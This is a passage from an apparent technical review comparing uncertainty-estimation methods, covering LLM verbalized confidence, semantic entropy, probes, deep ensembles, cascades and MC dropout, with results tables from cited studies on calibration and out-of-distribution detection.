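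The penalty barely affected accuracy on HotpotQA, which was 62.1% with it and 63.0% without. Low ECE alone would be weak evidence of success, but AUROC also rose from 0.50 to 0.69, which shows the model learned to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

Token probabilities ranked the HotpotQA answers slightly better than the trained confidence did, with almost no extra compute, but they did worse on the other sets. Even on those sets, the trained model's average error of 21 points is large for anyone who takes its percentages literally. The trained model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before giving the number, which uses more tokens than giving the number alone.

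Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence levels that a model reports. A model that almost always reports 95% will seldom learn that 40% would earn a higher reward on a hard question. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a training stage before reinforcement learning, in which the model learns a wider range of confidence levels from its own sampled attempts. This improved both calibration and ranking across 16 benchmarks. *ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes the model without reinforcement learning, using a version of the Brier score that is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the confidence value closest to its true chance of being right. Both methods use most of their extra compute during training, and users still need only one answer per question.

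### Semantic entropy

The main alternative to asking a model is to sample several answers and check whether they agree. Comparing the exact text would exaggerate the disagreement, because a model can express one answer in many ways. Semantic entropy, on which Karimi and colleagues built their conformal method, therefore groups the answers by meaning first:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, with some randomness in the choice of tokens.
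2. Use a language model to check which answers mean the same thing, and put those in one group.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups' shares.

Suppose a model answers a question about Australia's capital five times with "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne". The first three belong in one group, so the shares are 60%, 20% and 20%:

H = −[0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2] ≈ 1.37 bits

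If all five answers meant Canberra, the entropy would be zero. Without grouping by meaning, each wording would count as a different answer, and the entropy would be 2.32 bits in both cases.

Five answers give only a coarse estimate, as five ensemble members do. They can split into groups in only seven combinations of sizes, so this calculation can produce only seven values. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), who studied repeated grading of students' work by language models in *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, warn that entropy can fluctuate widely with few samples.

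Agreement between answers can be a strong signal when more answers are sampled. For part of their comparison, Tao and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question and measured how many contradicted the original. The questions were multiple-choice, so they could compare the chosen letters without grouping answers by meaning. For Qwen3-32B, sampling reached an AUROC of 0.817 and an ECE of 0.082, compared with 0.689 and 0.228 for the model's stated confidence. For Qwen3-0.6B, sampling reached an AUROC of only 0.628. Overall, sampling helped most with the larger models, for which each extra answer also takes more compute.

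### Measured prices

Cao, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models*, timed several methods on six open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Perplexity is the inverse of the average token probability in the earlier formula. Their own method, semantic token clustering, adds up the probabilities of tokens with similar meanings, such as "TV" and "television", so that a choice between synonyms does not count as doubt about the answer.

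The extra running times below are for Natural Questions, a set of 3,610 factual questions. Each range covers the six models, and the last column gives results on a second set, TriviaQA.

| Method | Extra answers | Extra running time | AUROC, Natural Questions | AUROC, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0 | 0.02–0.05% | 0.70–0.76 | 0.86–0.89 |
| Semantic token clustering | 0 | 0.5–2.6% | 0.77–0.83 | 0.88–0.90 |
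| P(True) | 0 | 7–14% | 0.49–0.73 | 0.53–0.87 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 248–324% | 0.74–0.81 | 0.82–0.84 |

For the largest model, answering all the questions took about 10 minutes. P(True) added one minute and semantic entropy added about 30. Sampling the five answers probably took more than 90% of the extra time for semantic entropy, because a simpler entropy measure that used the same answers without grouping them took nearly as long.

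Semantic entropy beat perplexity on Natural Questions for all six models, by 0.04 to 0.07. On TriviaQA, perplexity did better for all six, so semantic entropy used more compute and produced a worse ranking. P(True)'s performance depended heavily on the model. On Natural Questions, it was no better than chance for Mistral-7B but reached 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B. Cao and colleagues' own method beat semantic entropy in every case and added less than 3% to the running time on Natural Questions, though independent tests would make this result more convincing. Their method needs token probabilities and the model's internal representations of its vocabulary, which closed models usually don't provide.

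Cao and colleagues did not time verbalized confidence, but the relative compute it adds depends largely on the length of the answer. If stating a percentage takes ten tokens, it makes a 1,000-token answer 1% longer and a five-token answer three times as long. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes that asking for confidence in a separate call after the answer also adds compute. It warns that users may trust a precise number too much, even when calibration is good on average.

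### Errors that the model repeats

Sampling measures how much a model's answers vary, so it misses errors that the model makes consistently. Suppose a model has learned the wrong capital for Australia and answers "Sydney" 95% of the time and "Canberra" 5% of the time. Five samples will all be "Sydney" on about 77% of attempts, giving an entropy of zero.

More samples would not solve the problem. Even with unlimited samples, the entropy of these answers would be about 0.29 bits. If the same model gave the right answer to another question 80% of the time and one wrong answer the other 20%, the entropy would be 0.72 bits. Semantic entropy would therefore rate the model as more reliable on the question it usually gets wrong. Ensembles have the same weakness when their members make the same mistakes.

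Repeated errors can also limit AUROC. Suppose a model gives the same answer in every sample for 40% of the questions it gets wrong and 70% of those it gets right. Entropy is zero for both groups, so it cannot separate them. Even if entropy ranked every other wrong answer above every right one, the AUROC could not exceed 0.74, however many samples the user drew.

Verbalized confidence and P(True) could in principle catch some errors that a model makes consistently, because the model might repeat an answer while giving it a low probability of being right. But without suitable training, whatever makes the model repeat an error may also make it confident in that error. A method trained on answers labeled right or wrong can also learn that the model is often mistaken about a certain kind of question, even when the model's answers never vary.

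### Reading the model's activations

Activation probes can use that information without asking the model a further question. As a language model processes a question, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict from these numbers whether the model's answer will be right. The model calculates the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little compute per query, but its developer needs access to the activations and a set of answers marked right or wrong.

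*Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with semantic entropy on models with 3 to 8 billion weights. For each question, semantic entropy used 32 sampled answers and compared them in pairs, which takes about 1,000 comparisons. The probes were trained on 4,000 questions, and the test set had another 1,000. The table gives average AUROC for predicting wrong answers.

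| Method | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, 32 samples | 0.804 | 0.663 |
| Probe trained on right and wrong answers | 0.771 | 0.679 |
| Probe trained to predict semantic entropy | 0.759 | 0.628 |

The probe trained on right and wrong answers came close to semantic entropy on TriviaQA, which mainly tests factual recall, and did slightly better on MMLU, which requires more reasoning. Its lead on MMLU was small compared with the variation between models. On both sets, this probe also beat the one trained to imitate semantic entropy. One would expect this if correctness labels help to catch repeated errors, but the experiment did not isolate such errors.

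Probes do not always work this well. Damani and colleagues tested a linear probe that reached only 0.55 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.69 for the trained verbal confidence. Their probe read the final layer, while Phillips and colleagues chose the layer that best predicted the model's uncertainty, which may explain part of the difference. The two studies also used different models and questions, so we can't tell from either whether a probe would beat a well-trained verbal estimate on the same model. A developer who already has the labelled answers could test both with little extra compute, but the user of a closed model can usually only ask the model how confident it is.

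## Does an ensemble detect more than one larger model at the same cost?

A developer with enough compute to train and run five networks could use it on a single larger one instead. Comparing an ensemble with one of its own members can't show which option is better, because the ensemble uses more compute and almost any model improves with more compute. Defenders of ensembles reply that a single network, however large, has no other members whose predictions could differ from its own. Critics doubt that these differences explain why ensembles work.

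### Disagreement follows the members' own uncertainty

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) make the critics' case in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* They collected 137 existing CIFAR-10 models and 78 ImageNet models, and formed ensembles by training five copies of each of ten designs on CIFAR-10 and three designs on ImageNet. They tested the models on familiar images and on three kinds of shifted images: new photographs gathered by the original procedure, photographs of the same classes from another source, and photographs with added blur, fog and similar damage.

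They measured the uncertainty of a set of probabilities p as the chance that two labels drawn from it would differ:

U(p) = 1 − (p_1² + … + p_K²)

Like entropy, this measure splits exactly into two parts for an ensemble with average prediction p̄:

U(p̄) = variance among the members + average of the members' own U

The variance is the ensemble's diversity, or disagreement. If one member gives "dog" 99% and another gives it 1%, 0.48 of the total 0.50 comes from disagreement and 0.02 from the members' own uncertainty. If they give it 60% and 40%, 0.02 comes from disagreement and 0.48 from their own uncertainty.

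Disagreement was higher on shifted images, but so was the members' own uncertainty. Abe and colleagues therefore compared familiar and shifted images on which the members were equally uncertain on average. The difference in disagreement then almost vanished, and in every case it was only a few percentage points, statistically insignificant, or both. So when an ensemble's members are moderately unsure about a photograph, how much they disagree is very weak evidence of whether it comes from a shifted source. That information is already in the members' own uncertainty, which a single network also produces.

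The same control does detect extra disagreement in a model that has it. Abe and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to 25 noisy points. Its epistemic uncertainty was much higher outside the range of the data than inside it, even among predictions with the same estimated noise.

All the shifts in the image tests were covariate shifts, however, so the tests did not include objects from new classes.

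### Four narrow networks and one wide one

Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s, a common 18-layer image network, with one wider network, WideResNet-18-4. The two had nearly identical Brier scores, 0.084 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 0.210 on newly gathered ones. Both models also improved on a single ResNet-18 for mostly the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on the ordinary images and 0.76 on the new ones, about as high as between two ensembles of matched performance.

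For the Brier score, the variance among members' predictions exactly equals the improvement from averaging them. Abe and colleagues conclude that disagreement on an image mainly predicts how much a larger network would improve the answer. On this view, high disagreement suggests that the model is too small for the image, and more training data might not fix that.

In a further test, ensembles were more accurate on shifted images than their members, but no more accurate than single networks that matched them on familiar images. Among single networks, accuracy on familiar images closely predicts accuracy on shifted ones. Ensembles fell on the same trend line, with coefficients that differed by at most 1%. Their Brier scores and calibration also followed the pattern of single networks, and the same was true of ensembles that mixed different designs.

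These results show that one network can match an ensemble, but not that it can do so with the same compute. Abe and colleagues matched the models on performance, not compute. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) describes the larger network as four times as wide as a ResNet-18. Making every layer four times as wide multiplies most of the arithmetic by 16, because each layer then has four times as many inputs and outputs. By that description, the wide network needs about four times the compute of the four-member ensemble it matched.

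### Objects from new classes

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ran the test with new classes. They trained five ResNet-50s on 200 ImageNet classes and showed them nine collections of other images, including plants, textures, medical images and random noise. They tried several scores, including the energy score, which uses the logits z before softmax:

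energy = −log[exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

Softmax discards the overall size of the logits, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 12, 11 and 10. The first set has an energy of about −2.4 and the second about −12.4. An input that produces weak evidence for every class gets a high energy, even if one class scores well above the rest.

The table shows averages over the nine collections. The last column is the share of OOD images that the detector missed when its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images.

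| Score | Networks run | AUROC | OOD images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1 | 0.860 | 62% |
| Energy | 1 | 0.886 | 48% |
| Mutual information | 5 | 0.835 | 79% |
| Average of the members' entropies | 5 | 0.881 | 57% |
| Average of the members' energies | 5 | 0.902 | 43% |

Mutual information, the usual measure of disagreement between ensemble members, required five networks and did worse than the entropy of a single network's predictions. Members can disagree strongly only if each is confident, and on most of these images they were not. Mutual information did best only on a collection of images chosen because a ResNet had made confident but wrong predictions on them.

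Xia and Bouganis therefore agree with Abe and colleagues that disagreement is a poor explanation for the success of ensembles, but they still found that ensembles detect more. They attribute this to each network missing different images, so that averaging the networks' scores cancels some of their mistakes. Even so, switching one network's score from entropy to energy, which takes no extra compute, raised the average AUROC more than the further step of averaging the energies of five networks. However, the switch slightly lowered the AUROC on the new classes that most resembled the familiar ones.

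### More members or a bigger network

The 2022 study did not include a larger single network. The same researchers, Xia and Bouganis, added that comparison in *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation* (2023). They trained five sizes each of two efficient image-model designs, EfficientNet and MobileNet-V2, on the full ImageNet, then compared pairs of equal-sized networks with larger single ones, counting the multiplications needed per image.

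One test measured coverage at 5% risk, the share of images for which a system can give an answer while keeping errors among its answers to 5%. A larger single network did slightly better than a pair of smaller ones at low compute, but the pair did better at high compute. Enlarging a network that is already big seems to help less than training a second one.

Pairs of networks consistently missed fewer images from new classes than their individual members did. Making a single network larger usually helped too, but some larger versions of EfficientNet detected no more than smaller ones on a collection of plant photographs. Xia and Bouganis note that earlier work on ResNets found more consistent gains from size, though with different OOD images. Their evidence comes from two image collections and two families of networks, and a better design might beat both a pair and a larger network.

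### Running the second network only when it matters

A cascade can reduce the cost of an ensemble by running the second member only on some inputs. Ordinary cascades pass on every input about which the first network is unsure. This works well for accuracy but wastes compute when the system can abstain, since it would reject the most uncertain inputs anyway. The window-based cascade passes on only borderline cases:

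1. Choose the uncertainty threshold at which the first network would reject an input.
2. Mark a window around it that contains, for example, the 10% of familiar inputs just below the threshold and the 10% just above.
3. Run the first network on every input. If its uncertainty falls outside the window, accept or reject the input straight away.
4. If it falls inside, run the second network, average the results, and decide using a threshold set for the whole cascade.

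This takes about 12,000 forward passes for 10,000 familiar photographs, compared with 20,000 for the full pair. Xia and Bouganis measured the effect with ResNet-50s on ImageNet.

| | Coverage at 5% risk | Multiplications per image | Time per image on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 54.2% | 4.09 billion | 39.7 ms |
| Window-based cascade | 57.0% | 4.91 billion | 50.6 ms |
| Full pair | 57.5% | 8.18 billion | 84.2 ms |

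The cascade kept about 85% of the pair's gain in coverage with 20% more arithmetic than a single network, although the time per image rose by 27%. A cascade of two mid-sized EfficientNets (B2) reached about the same coverage as one large EfficientNet (B4) with less than 30% of the multiplications. The large network must therefore take at least four times the arithmetic of one mid-sized network. Every network made the same number of passes through the training data, so training both mid-sized networks should also have taken at most about half the compute of training the large one.

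The savings shrink when many inputs are OOD, because OOD inputs tend to fall inside the window. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the window contained 15% of the familiar images. When half of all images were OOD, about 50% of all images went to the second network, which implies that about 85% of the OOD images went there. If only 1% of images were OOD, about 16% of all images would go to the second network, so the slowdown matters mainly when many OOD inputs arrive suddenly. Recomputing the window from recent unlabelled inputs restored most of the savings, and the cascades then matched or beat single networks in every OOD test.

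Once an image classifier is fairly big, the evidence therefore favours a small ensemble over a much larger network. This assumes the developer averages the members' scores instead of relying on their disagreement.

### Why disagreement shrinks in larger models

Kirsch argues in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* that large models agree closely because each behaves like an average of many smaller ones, and he illustrates this with random forests. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input. Kirsch trained ten forests on a few points from a noisy wave and increased the number of trees in each from 1 to 64. The forests' predictions became more and more similar, even in the gaps between the points. The average of 64 independent trees has 1/64 the variance of a single tree.

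Experiments with neural networks on handwritten digits fit this argument, but they show that the practical harm may be small. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten simple networks on the digits at several widths and tested them on pictures of clothing. As the width grew about 128-fold, the gap in average mutual information between clothing and digits fell from 0.188 to 0.100. The AUROC for flagging clothing still rose from 0.824 to 0.848, because disagreement had shrunk on digits as well. A wider model would miss more clothing if it kept a small model's alarm threshold, but not if the threshold were recalibrated. Kirsch also cites work in which ensembles of wider networks trained on CIFAR-10 were significantly worse at flagging OOD inputs, so the digit result may not hold for harder images.

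Kirsch recovered much of the lost disagreement from one wide network by finding ten different subsets of its weights that each worked as a classifier. The mutual information computed from the subsets' predictions was nearly as high as that of a separately trained ensemble. However, the added disagreement did not mean better detection, since the entropy of the subsets' average prediction flagged clothing less well than the entropy of the original network's prediction.

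### Theory for very wide networks

Mathematicians can analyse a simplified network called a random-feature model. Its hidden units are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. Dern and colleagues studied models with more features than training examples, which can fit the training data perfectly. They proved that, without a penalty on large weights, the average of infinitely many such models makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. With a finite budget, the average of several models makes nearly the same predictions as one model with the same total number of features.

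This is because the random variation in a model's prediction is roughly inversely proportional to its number of features. One model with four times as many features has about a quarter of the variance, and so does the average of four separate models of the original size. In this setting, members disagree only because each is too narrow, so their disagreement measures how far a prediction would move if the model were wider. Abe and colleagues inferred the same from image networks.

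If the features also follow a Gaussian distribution, the variance among members has a simple form for D features and N training examples:

variance at input x = C × r(x)² / (D − N − 1)

Here C depends on the training data but not on x, and r(x)² is the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, which grows with distance from the data. With 1,000 examples, increasing the number of features from 2,000 to 11,000 divides the variance by about ten at every input, so the ranking of inputs and the AUROC stay the same, much as in Kirsch's digit experiment. For more realistic features, Dern and colleagues found that the variance could differ substantially from r(x)², so disagreement might be low even far from the data.

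*No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024) proves that error is lowest when a fixed number of features all go into one model rather than being divided equally among several, provided developers choose the best penalty on large weights. But the theorem is about prediction error, and a model with lower error isn't necessarily better at flagging new classes.

Matching an ensemble and a single model by their total number of features also favours the single model when compute is the constraint. The arithmetic per query grows in proportion to the number of features in a random-feature model, but with the square of the width in a deep network, so four networks need only a quarter as much arithmetic as one that is four times as wide. Dern and colleagues found similar errors for small neural networks and ensembles with equal numbers of weights, but only on a tabular dataset of house prices.

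Kirsch also draws a tentative link to the theory of infinitely wide neural networks, in which networks trained from different random starts can learn the same function. They agree completely only if their outputs before training are negligible. Otherwise, random differences between those outputs can persist away from the training data. *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) analyses networks of large but finite width and traces their disagreement to two sources of noise that ordinary training does not remove. Disagreement may therefore shrink as networks grow, but not disappear.

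### What carries over to language models

Training several large language models from scratch is rarely affordable, so a practical ensemble has to share most of its weights. One option is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a pretrained model and trains a small correction to some of its weight matrices:

W_i = W + B_i A_i

A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights. If B_i has 8 columns and A_i has 8 rows, the correction has 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many. Five members would add about 2% to the storage for that matrix, and training them would take much less compute than five full training runs.

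However, the members still need five passes per query. Five passes through a model with 8 billion weights take roughly as much arithmetic as one pass through a model with 40 billion, so the dispute over image networks applies here too. The LoRA members' predictions may also differ less, because the members share all the pretrained weights and B_i usually starts at zero, which means they all begin as the same model.

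Khan and T tested an option that needs no training. Many people who run language models on their own computers save memory by storing the weights at reduced precision (quantization). Khan and T had an 8-bit copy of a model with 0.6 billion weights answer 8,398 multiple-choice questions, and checked whether lower-precision copies disagreed more when it was wrong. They measured cost as the weight data read per question, with one pass of the 8-bit copy as the unit.

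| Model and score | Total cost | Accuracy | AUROC for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights, entropy | 1.0 | 49.5% | 0.686 |
| Same model plus four 4-bit copies, share disagreeing | 3.2 | 49.5% | 0.574 |
| 1.7 billion weights, entropy | 3.2 | 67.5% | 0.767 |

With the same compute, the larger model was much more accurate and much better at detecting its own errors. The two AUROCs aren't strictly comparable, because each model makes different errors and the larger model's figure comes from a held-out half of the questions. But the four copies were worse at detecting errors than the small model's own entropy, and their mutual information was no better than chance.

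The copies failed largely because 4-bit rounding damaged such a small model. One copy changed about half of the answers. A 3-bit copy was close to guessing and disagreed most when the 8-bit copy was confident, so one measure of disagreement did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.41. Rounding to 6 bits did less damage, but that copy's disagreement mostly tracked the entropy, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Random noise of the same size as the 4-bit rounding errors worked about as well as the rounding itself.

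This is evidence against using damaged copies in place of an ensemble, but we can infer little from it about separately trained models. Khan and T tested only two small models with simple simulated rounding, and larger models usually tolerate quantization better.

### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive test would fix the total compute and vary only the number of networks that share it. For each of several amounts of compute, researchers would train one large network, two networks with half the compute each, and four with a quarter each. They would tune each option separately, because a poorly tuned large network would make ensembles look better than they are. Each option would also need to use the same amount of arithmetic per query, and researchers would evaluate cascades separately.

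Researchers would then test every option on both damaged images of known classes and images of new classes. They would use the same scores for every option, such as entropy and energy, and compare the shares of OOD inputs caught at a 5% false-alarm rate. They would also repeat Abe and colleagues' control on the new classes, to see whether disagreement between members helps detection once the members' own uncertainty is equal.

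If the single network caught as many OOD inputs at every budget, developers would have no reason to use ensembles as detectors. If ensembles caught more only at high budgets, as the EfficientNet results suggest, developers could use the budget at which ensembles overtook the single network to decide when to train a second network instead of enlarging the first. The comparison is feasible for image networks, since Abe and colleagues' whole study took about 878 hours of computing. For language models, researchers could start with small ones trained from scratch and check whether any advantage for ensembles grows or shrinks with scale.

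## Which methods still work on unfamiliar inputs?

In their July 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg rate most of these methods low, medium or high on flagging OOD inputs and on calibration under shift. Low means little or no better than the softmax probability of one network, medium means clearly better than that, and high means comparable to a deep ensemble. In the table, compute costs are multiples of one ordinary network, M is the number of networks and S is the number of random samples.

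| Method | Training cost | Passes per query | Extra data needed | Flagging OOD inputs | Calibration under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 1 | 1 | None | Low (reference) | Low (reference) |
| Deep ensemble | M | M | None | High (reference) | High (reference) |
| MC dropout | 1 | S | None | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian network, variational | 2 | S | None | Medium | Medium |
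| Last-layer Laplace | Small addition after training | 1 | None | Low | Medium |
| SNGP | Slightly over 1 | 1 | None | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| DDU and relatives | Slightly over 1 | 1 | None | High | Medium to high |
| BatchEnsemble | 1 | 1, in a larger batch | None | Low | Low |
| Evidential networks | 1 | 1 | Sample OOD inputs, for some versions | Medium to high | Medium |
| Temperature scaling | Small addition after training | 1 | Labelled calibration set | Not rated | Familiar data only |
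| Conformal prediction | Small addition after training | Almost no extra | Calibration set | Not rated | Guaranteed only if exchangeability holds |

An evidential network outputs a distribution over class probabilities in one pass, and a spread-out distribution is meant to indicate that the network has little evidence about the input. The survey does not rate verbalized confidence, but it describes the method as requiring little compute and being fragile, with calibration that gets worse under distribution shift.

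The ratings are qualitative and draw on studies with different networks, datasets and kinds of shift, so two methods with the same rating may never have been tested in the same experiment. Deep ensembles are rated high by definition. The ratings for deep ensembles, MC dropout and variational inference all draw on the same 2019 comparison. The main evidence for SNGP and DDU comes from the papers that introduced them, and BatchEnsemble's low rating is based on one of three conflicting studies.

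### The origin of the standard ranking

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues made that comparison in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained classifiers on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs, newsgroup posts, bacterial DNA and 37 million records of online advertisements. They then made the test data for most of these steadily less like the training data. They damaged the photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five intensities each. In the advertising records, used to predict clicks, they replaced a growing share of the category values with random ones.

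The methods included an ensemble of ten networks, MC dropout, variational inference and temperature scaling. On the photographs and advertisements, MC dropout averaged 128 passes per query, almost 13 times as many as the ensemble, but the ensemble needed ten times as many training runs.

The table shows expected calibration error (ECE) across all the altered versions of each test set. Each cell gives the median, followed by the level that the worst quarter of versions exceeded.

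| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.113 / 0.149 |
| MC dropout | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.085 / 0.116 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.100 / 0.141 |

On photographs, the ensemble's advantage is mostly on severely damaged images. MC dropout was slightly better calibrated at the CIFAR-10 median, but its calibration error at the 75th percentile was 0.174, compared with 0.110 for the ensemble. Temperature scaling, which sets its constant on familiar data, helped a good deal under mild damage and much less under heavy damage. On the advertisements, it made calibration worse than no correction.

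The standard ranking did not hold on the advertisements. MC dropout had the lowest ECE there, and the ensemble was no better calibrated than a single network. The ensemble still had the best Brier score until more than 60% of the category values were random. The Brier score depends on how well a method separates likely clicks from unlikely ones, as well as on calibration. Variational inference was the least accurate method on ordinary digit images but did best on heavily rotated or displaced ones. Ovadia and colleagues could not get it to work well on the advertisements and found it difficult to use on ImageNet.

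They also doubled the width of a single network to check whether the ensemble won only because it was bigger. The extra width did not improve the network's accuracy or calibration on inputs with medium or heavy damage, though Abe and colleagues later matched a four-member ensemble with a single network four times as wide.

For inputs from entirely new classes, Ovadia and colleagues mostly plotted the distributions of confidence and entropy, and did not report AUROC. In their bacterial test, the networks learned ten classes of bacteria and then received a mixture that included 60 others. Ensembles did best but were still far from reliable, since fewer than 65% of their answers with at least 90% confidence were right.

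Later tests that gave every method the same type of network partly support the ranking. Zamyatin and colleagues found that deep ensembles were strongest on familiar, damaged and unfamiliar photographs, and that MC dropout was a second choice that needed less compute. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared a wide range of methods on ImageNet. Deep ensembles clearly beat a single network at flagging pictures of textures, plants and animals from outside the training classes, but the single network was highly competitive when the task was to abstain on likely errors. Evidential networks were among the worst methods on both tasks, despite their medium-to-high rating in the survey.

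### Patients instead of blurred photographs

Blur and noise are convenient for testing because researchers can increase them step by step, but a hospital is more likely to encounter a new kind of patient. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, argue that a method that works on artificial damage may still fail on such patients. They trained models to predict deaths in intensive care from the first 48 hours of a patient's records, using two American datasets totalling about 59,000 stays. They left one group at a time out of the training data, such as patients with epilepsy or those admitted for planned treatment, then tested whether they could identify that group from the models' uncertainty.

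Almost every method, including MC dropout and three kinds of ensemble, failed to recognise unfamiliar groups other than newborns, whose records differed most from everyone else's. Two simple models of the data, which measure how typical a record looks without using the prediction task, also performed poorly on most groups, though not as badly as the other methods. They did best at recognising records from the other dataset.

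Ulmer and colleagues also multiplied one randomly chosen measurement by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, as a data-entry error might. Most methods got worse at detecting the altered inputs as the error grew, and ended up much worse than guessing. This fits Hein and colleagues' theorem about overconfidence far from the training data. Training several networks did not prevent the problem. A variational Bayesian network and an ensemble that ties each member to a different random starting point avoided it, but both predicted deaths less accurately than an ordinary network, the Bayesian one by a wide margin.

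Some of these groups may not need to be flagged, if the model predicts their deaths as accurately as anyone else's. Failing to flag the scaled measurements is harder to justify, because those records are clearly wrong and most models became more certain about them.

### Where Monte Carlo dropout came out ahead

*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (Chavare, July 2026) reports the sharpest reversal of the standard ranking. The task was to predict how a steel bumper beam deforms when it hits a barrier, given the thickness of its two parts. Chavare ran 90 conventional simulations, trained on 85 of them and tested on the other five. The study compared a model using MC dropout, with dropout rates learned during training and 50 passes per query, to an ensemble of ten networks of the same design.

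Each method made predictions for one point on the beam at 101 moments during the crash, with an error band of two standard deviations on either side of each prediction. If the errors follow a bell curve and the bands are well calibrated, about 95% of the true values should fall inside the bands.

| | MC dropout | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|
| True values inside the band | 100% | 42.2% |
| Average band width | 13.75 mm | 7.65 mm |
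| Average prediction error | 4.50% | 2.89% |
| Training runs | 1 | 10 |
| Passes per query | 50 | 10 |

The ensemble predicted the deformation more accurately, but its uncertainty band was too narrow and contained less than half the share of true values it should have. In two of the five tests, nine of the ten members made almost identical predictions with errors in the same direction, so only 5% and 6% of the true values fell inside the band. Coverage was 65% to 67% in the other three tests, partly because the tenth member had trained badly and its differing predictions widened the band.

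MC dropout achieved full coverage with a tenth of the training runs, though it needed five times as many passes per query. Full coverage is easier to reach than exactly 95%, since any sufficiently wide band achieves it. The five test crashes came from the same set of designs as the training data, so the experiment concerns overconfidence on familiar problems and can't establish which method would work better with a different bumper. It is good evidence that ensemble members can share an error, as Tangsali and colleagues' car study also suggested.

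In *Comparative assessment of uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for atherosclerosis risk stratification*, Sarafi, Ganitidis and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,378 ultrasound scans of the carotid artery in the neck to separate patients at high and low risk of cardiovascular disease. They then tested the models on two sets of unfamiliar inputs, 87 carotid scans from another hospital and 780 breast scans. The figures are AUROC values.

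| Task | MC dropout, 110 passes | Ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|
| Flag breast scans | 0.959 | 0.764 |
| Flag carotid scans from the other hospital | 0.793 | 0.787 |
| Predict errors on familiar scans | 0.593 | 0.751 |
| Predict errors at the other hospital | 0.547 | 0.445 |

MC dropout was much better than the ensemble at flagging the breast scans but much worse at predicting errors on familiar scans. On scans from the other hospital, neither method's uncertainty helped much in deciding which answers to trust, even though both methods detected fairly well that the scans were different.

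However, the comparison was not controlled. The dropout model kept a pretrained image network fixed and trained only a small classifier on top, while the three ensemble members had different designs and Sarafi and colleagues retrained each of them on the carotid scans. Fixed features may preserve general information about images that retraining discards, in which case the result would be due more to the features than to dropout. Neither model was good at the underlying task, with an AUROC of 0.60 for the dropout model and 0.65 for the ensemble.

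MC dropout also performed best in *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026), a paper on devices that read imagined movements from brain signals. Across its datasets, MC dropout beat both the deep ensemble and the plain softmax score, which were statistically indistinguishable from each other. DDU and a closely related method came last. Gillis and Trappenberg rate those two methods highly, so the methods' good record on photographs may not carry over to brain signals.

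### Where one pass was enough

In a small test of object detection for self-driving cars, the method that needed the least compute performed best. netidee's *Final Evaluation and Conclusion* (2025), a report on a student project supported by this Austrian funding programme, compared four ways of estimating uncertainty with a compact object detector. The models were trained on street scenes in mostly clear weather, then tested on fog, rain and scenes from other datasets. The best method was the baseline, which used one minus the detector's confidence as its uncertainty estimate.

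The baseline was best on all four measures of uncertainty. It processed about 21 images per second on an ordinary processor, compared with 16 for the ensemble and fewer than 7 for MC dropout. An evidential method came close to the baseline in both speed and quality.

The ensemble in this test copied only parts of the network, so the result doesn't apply directly to separately trained detectors. The test also measured only whether uncertainty separated correct detections from incorrect ones, not whether a detector could recognise an object of an unknown kind. A car's detector may miss such an object entirely and so give no confidence estimate for it.

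*Courtroom Analogy* (2026) proposes a new single-pass evidential network and compares it with an ensemble of five on CIFAR-10. The network scored 91.6 out of 100 at flagging images of house numbers as unfamiliar, and the ensemble scored 84.8. On CIFAR-100 photographs, which are more like the CIFAR-10 ones, the two scored 89.3 and 89.2. The ensemble was slightly better at predicting errors. As with DDU, the favourable results come from the method's inventors, and older evidential networks have done poorly in independent tests.

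### Language models beyond their training questions

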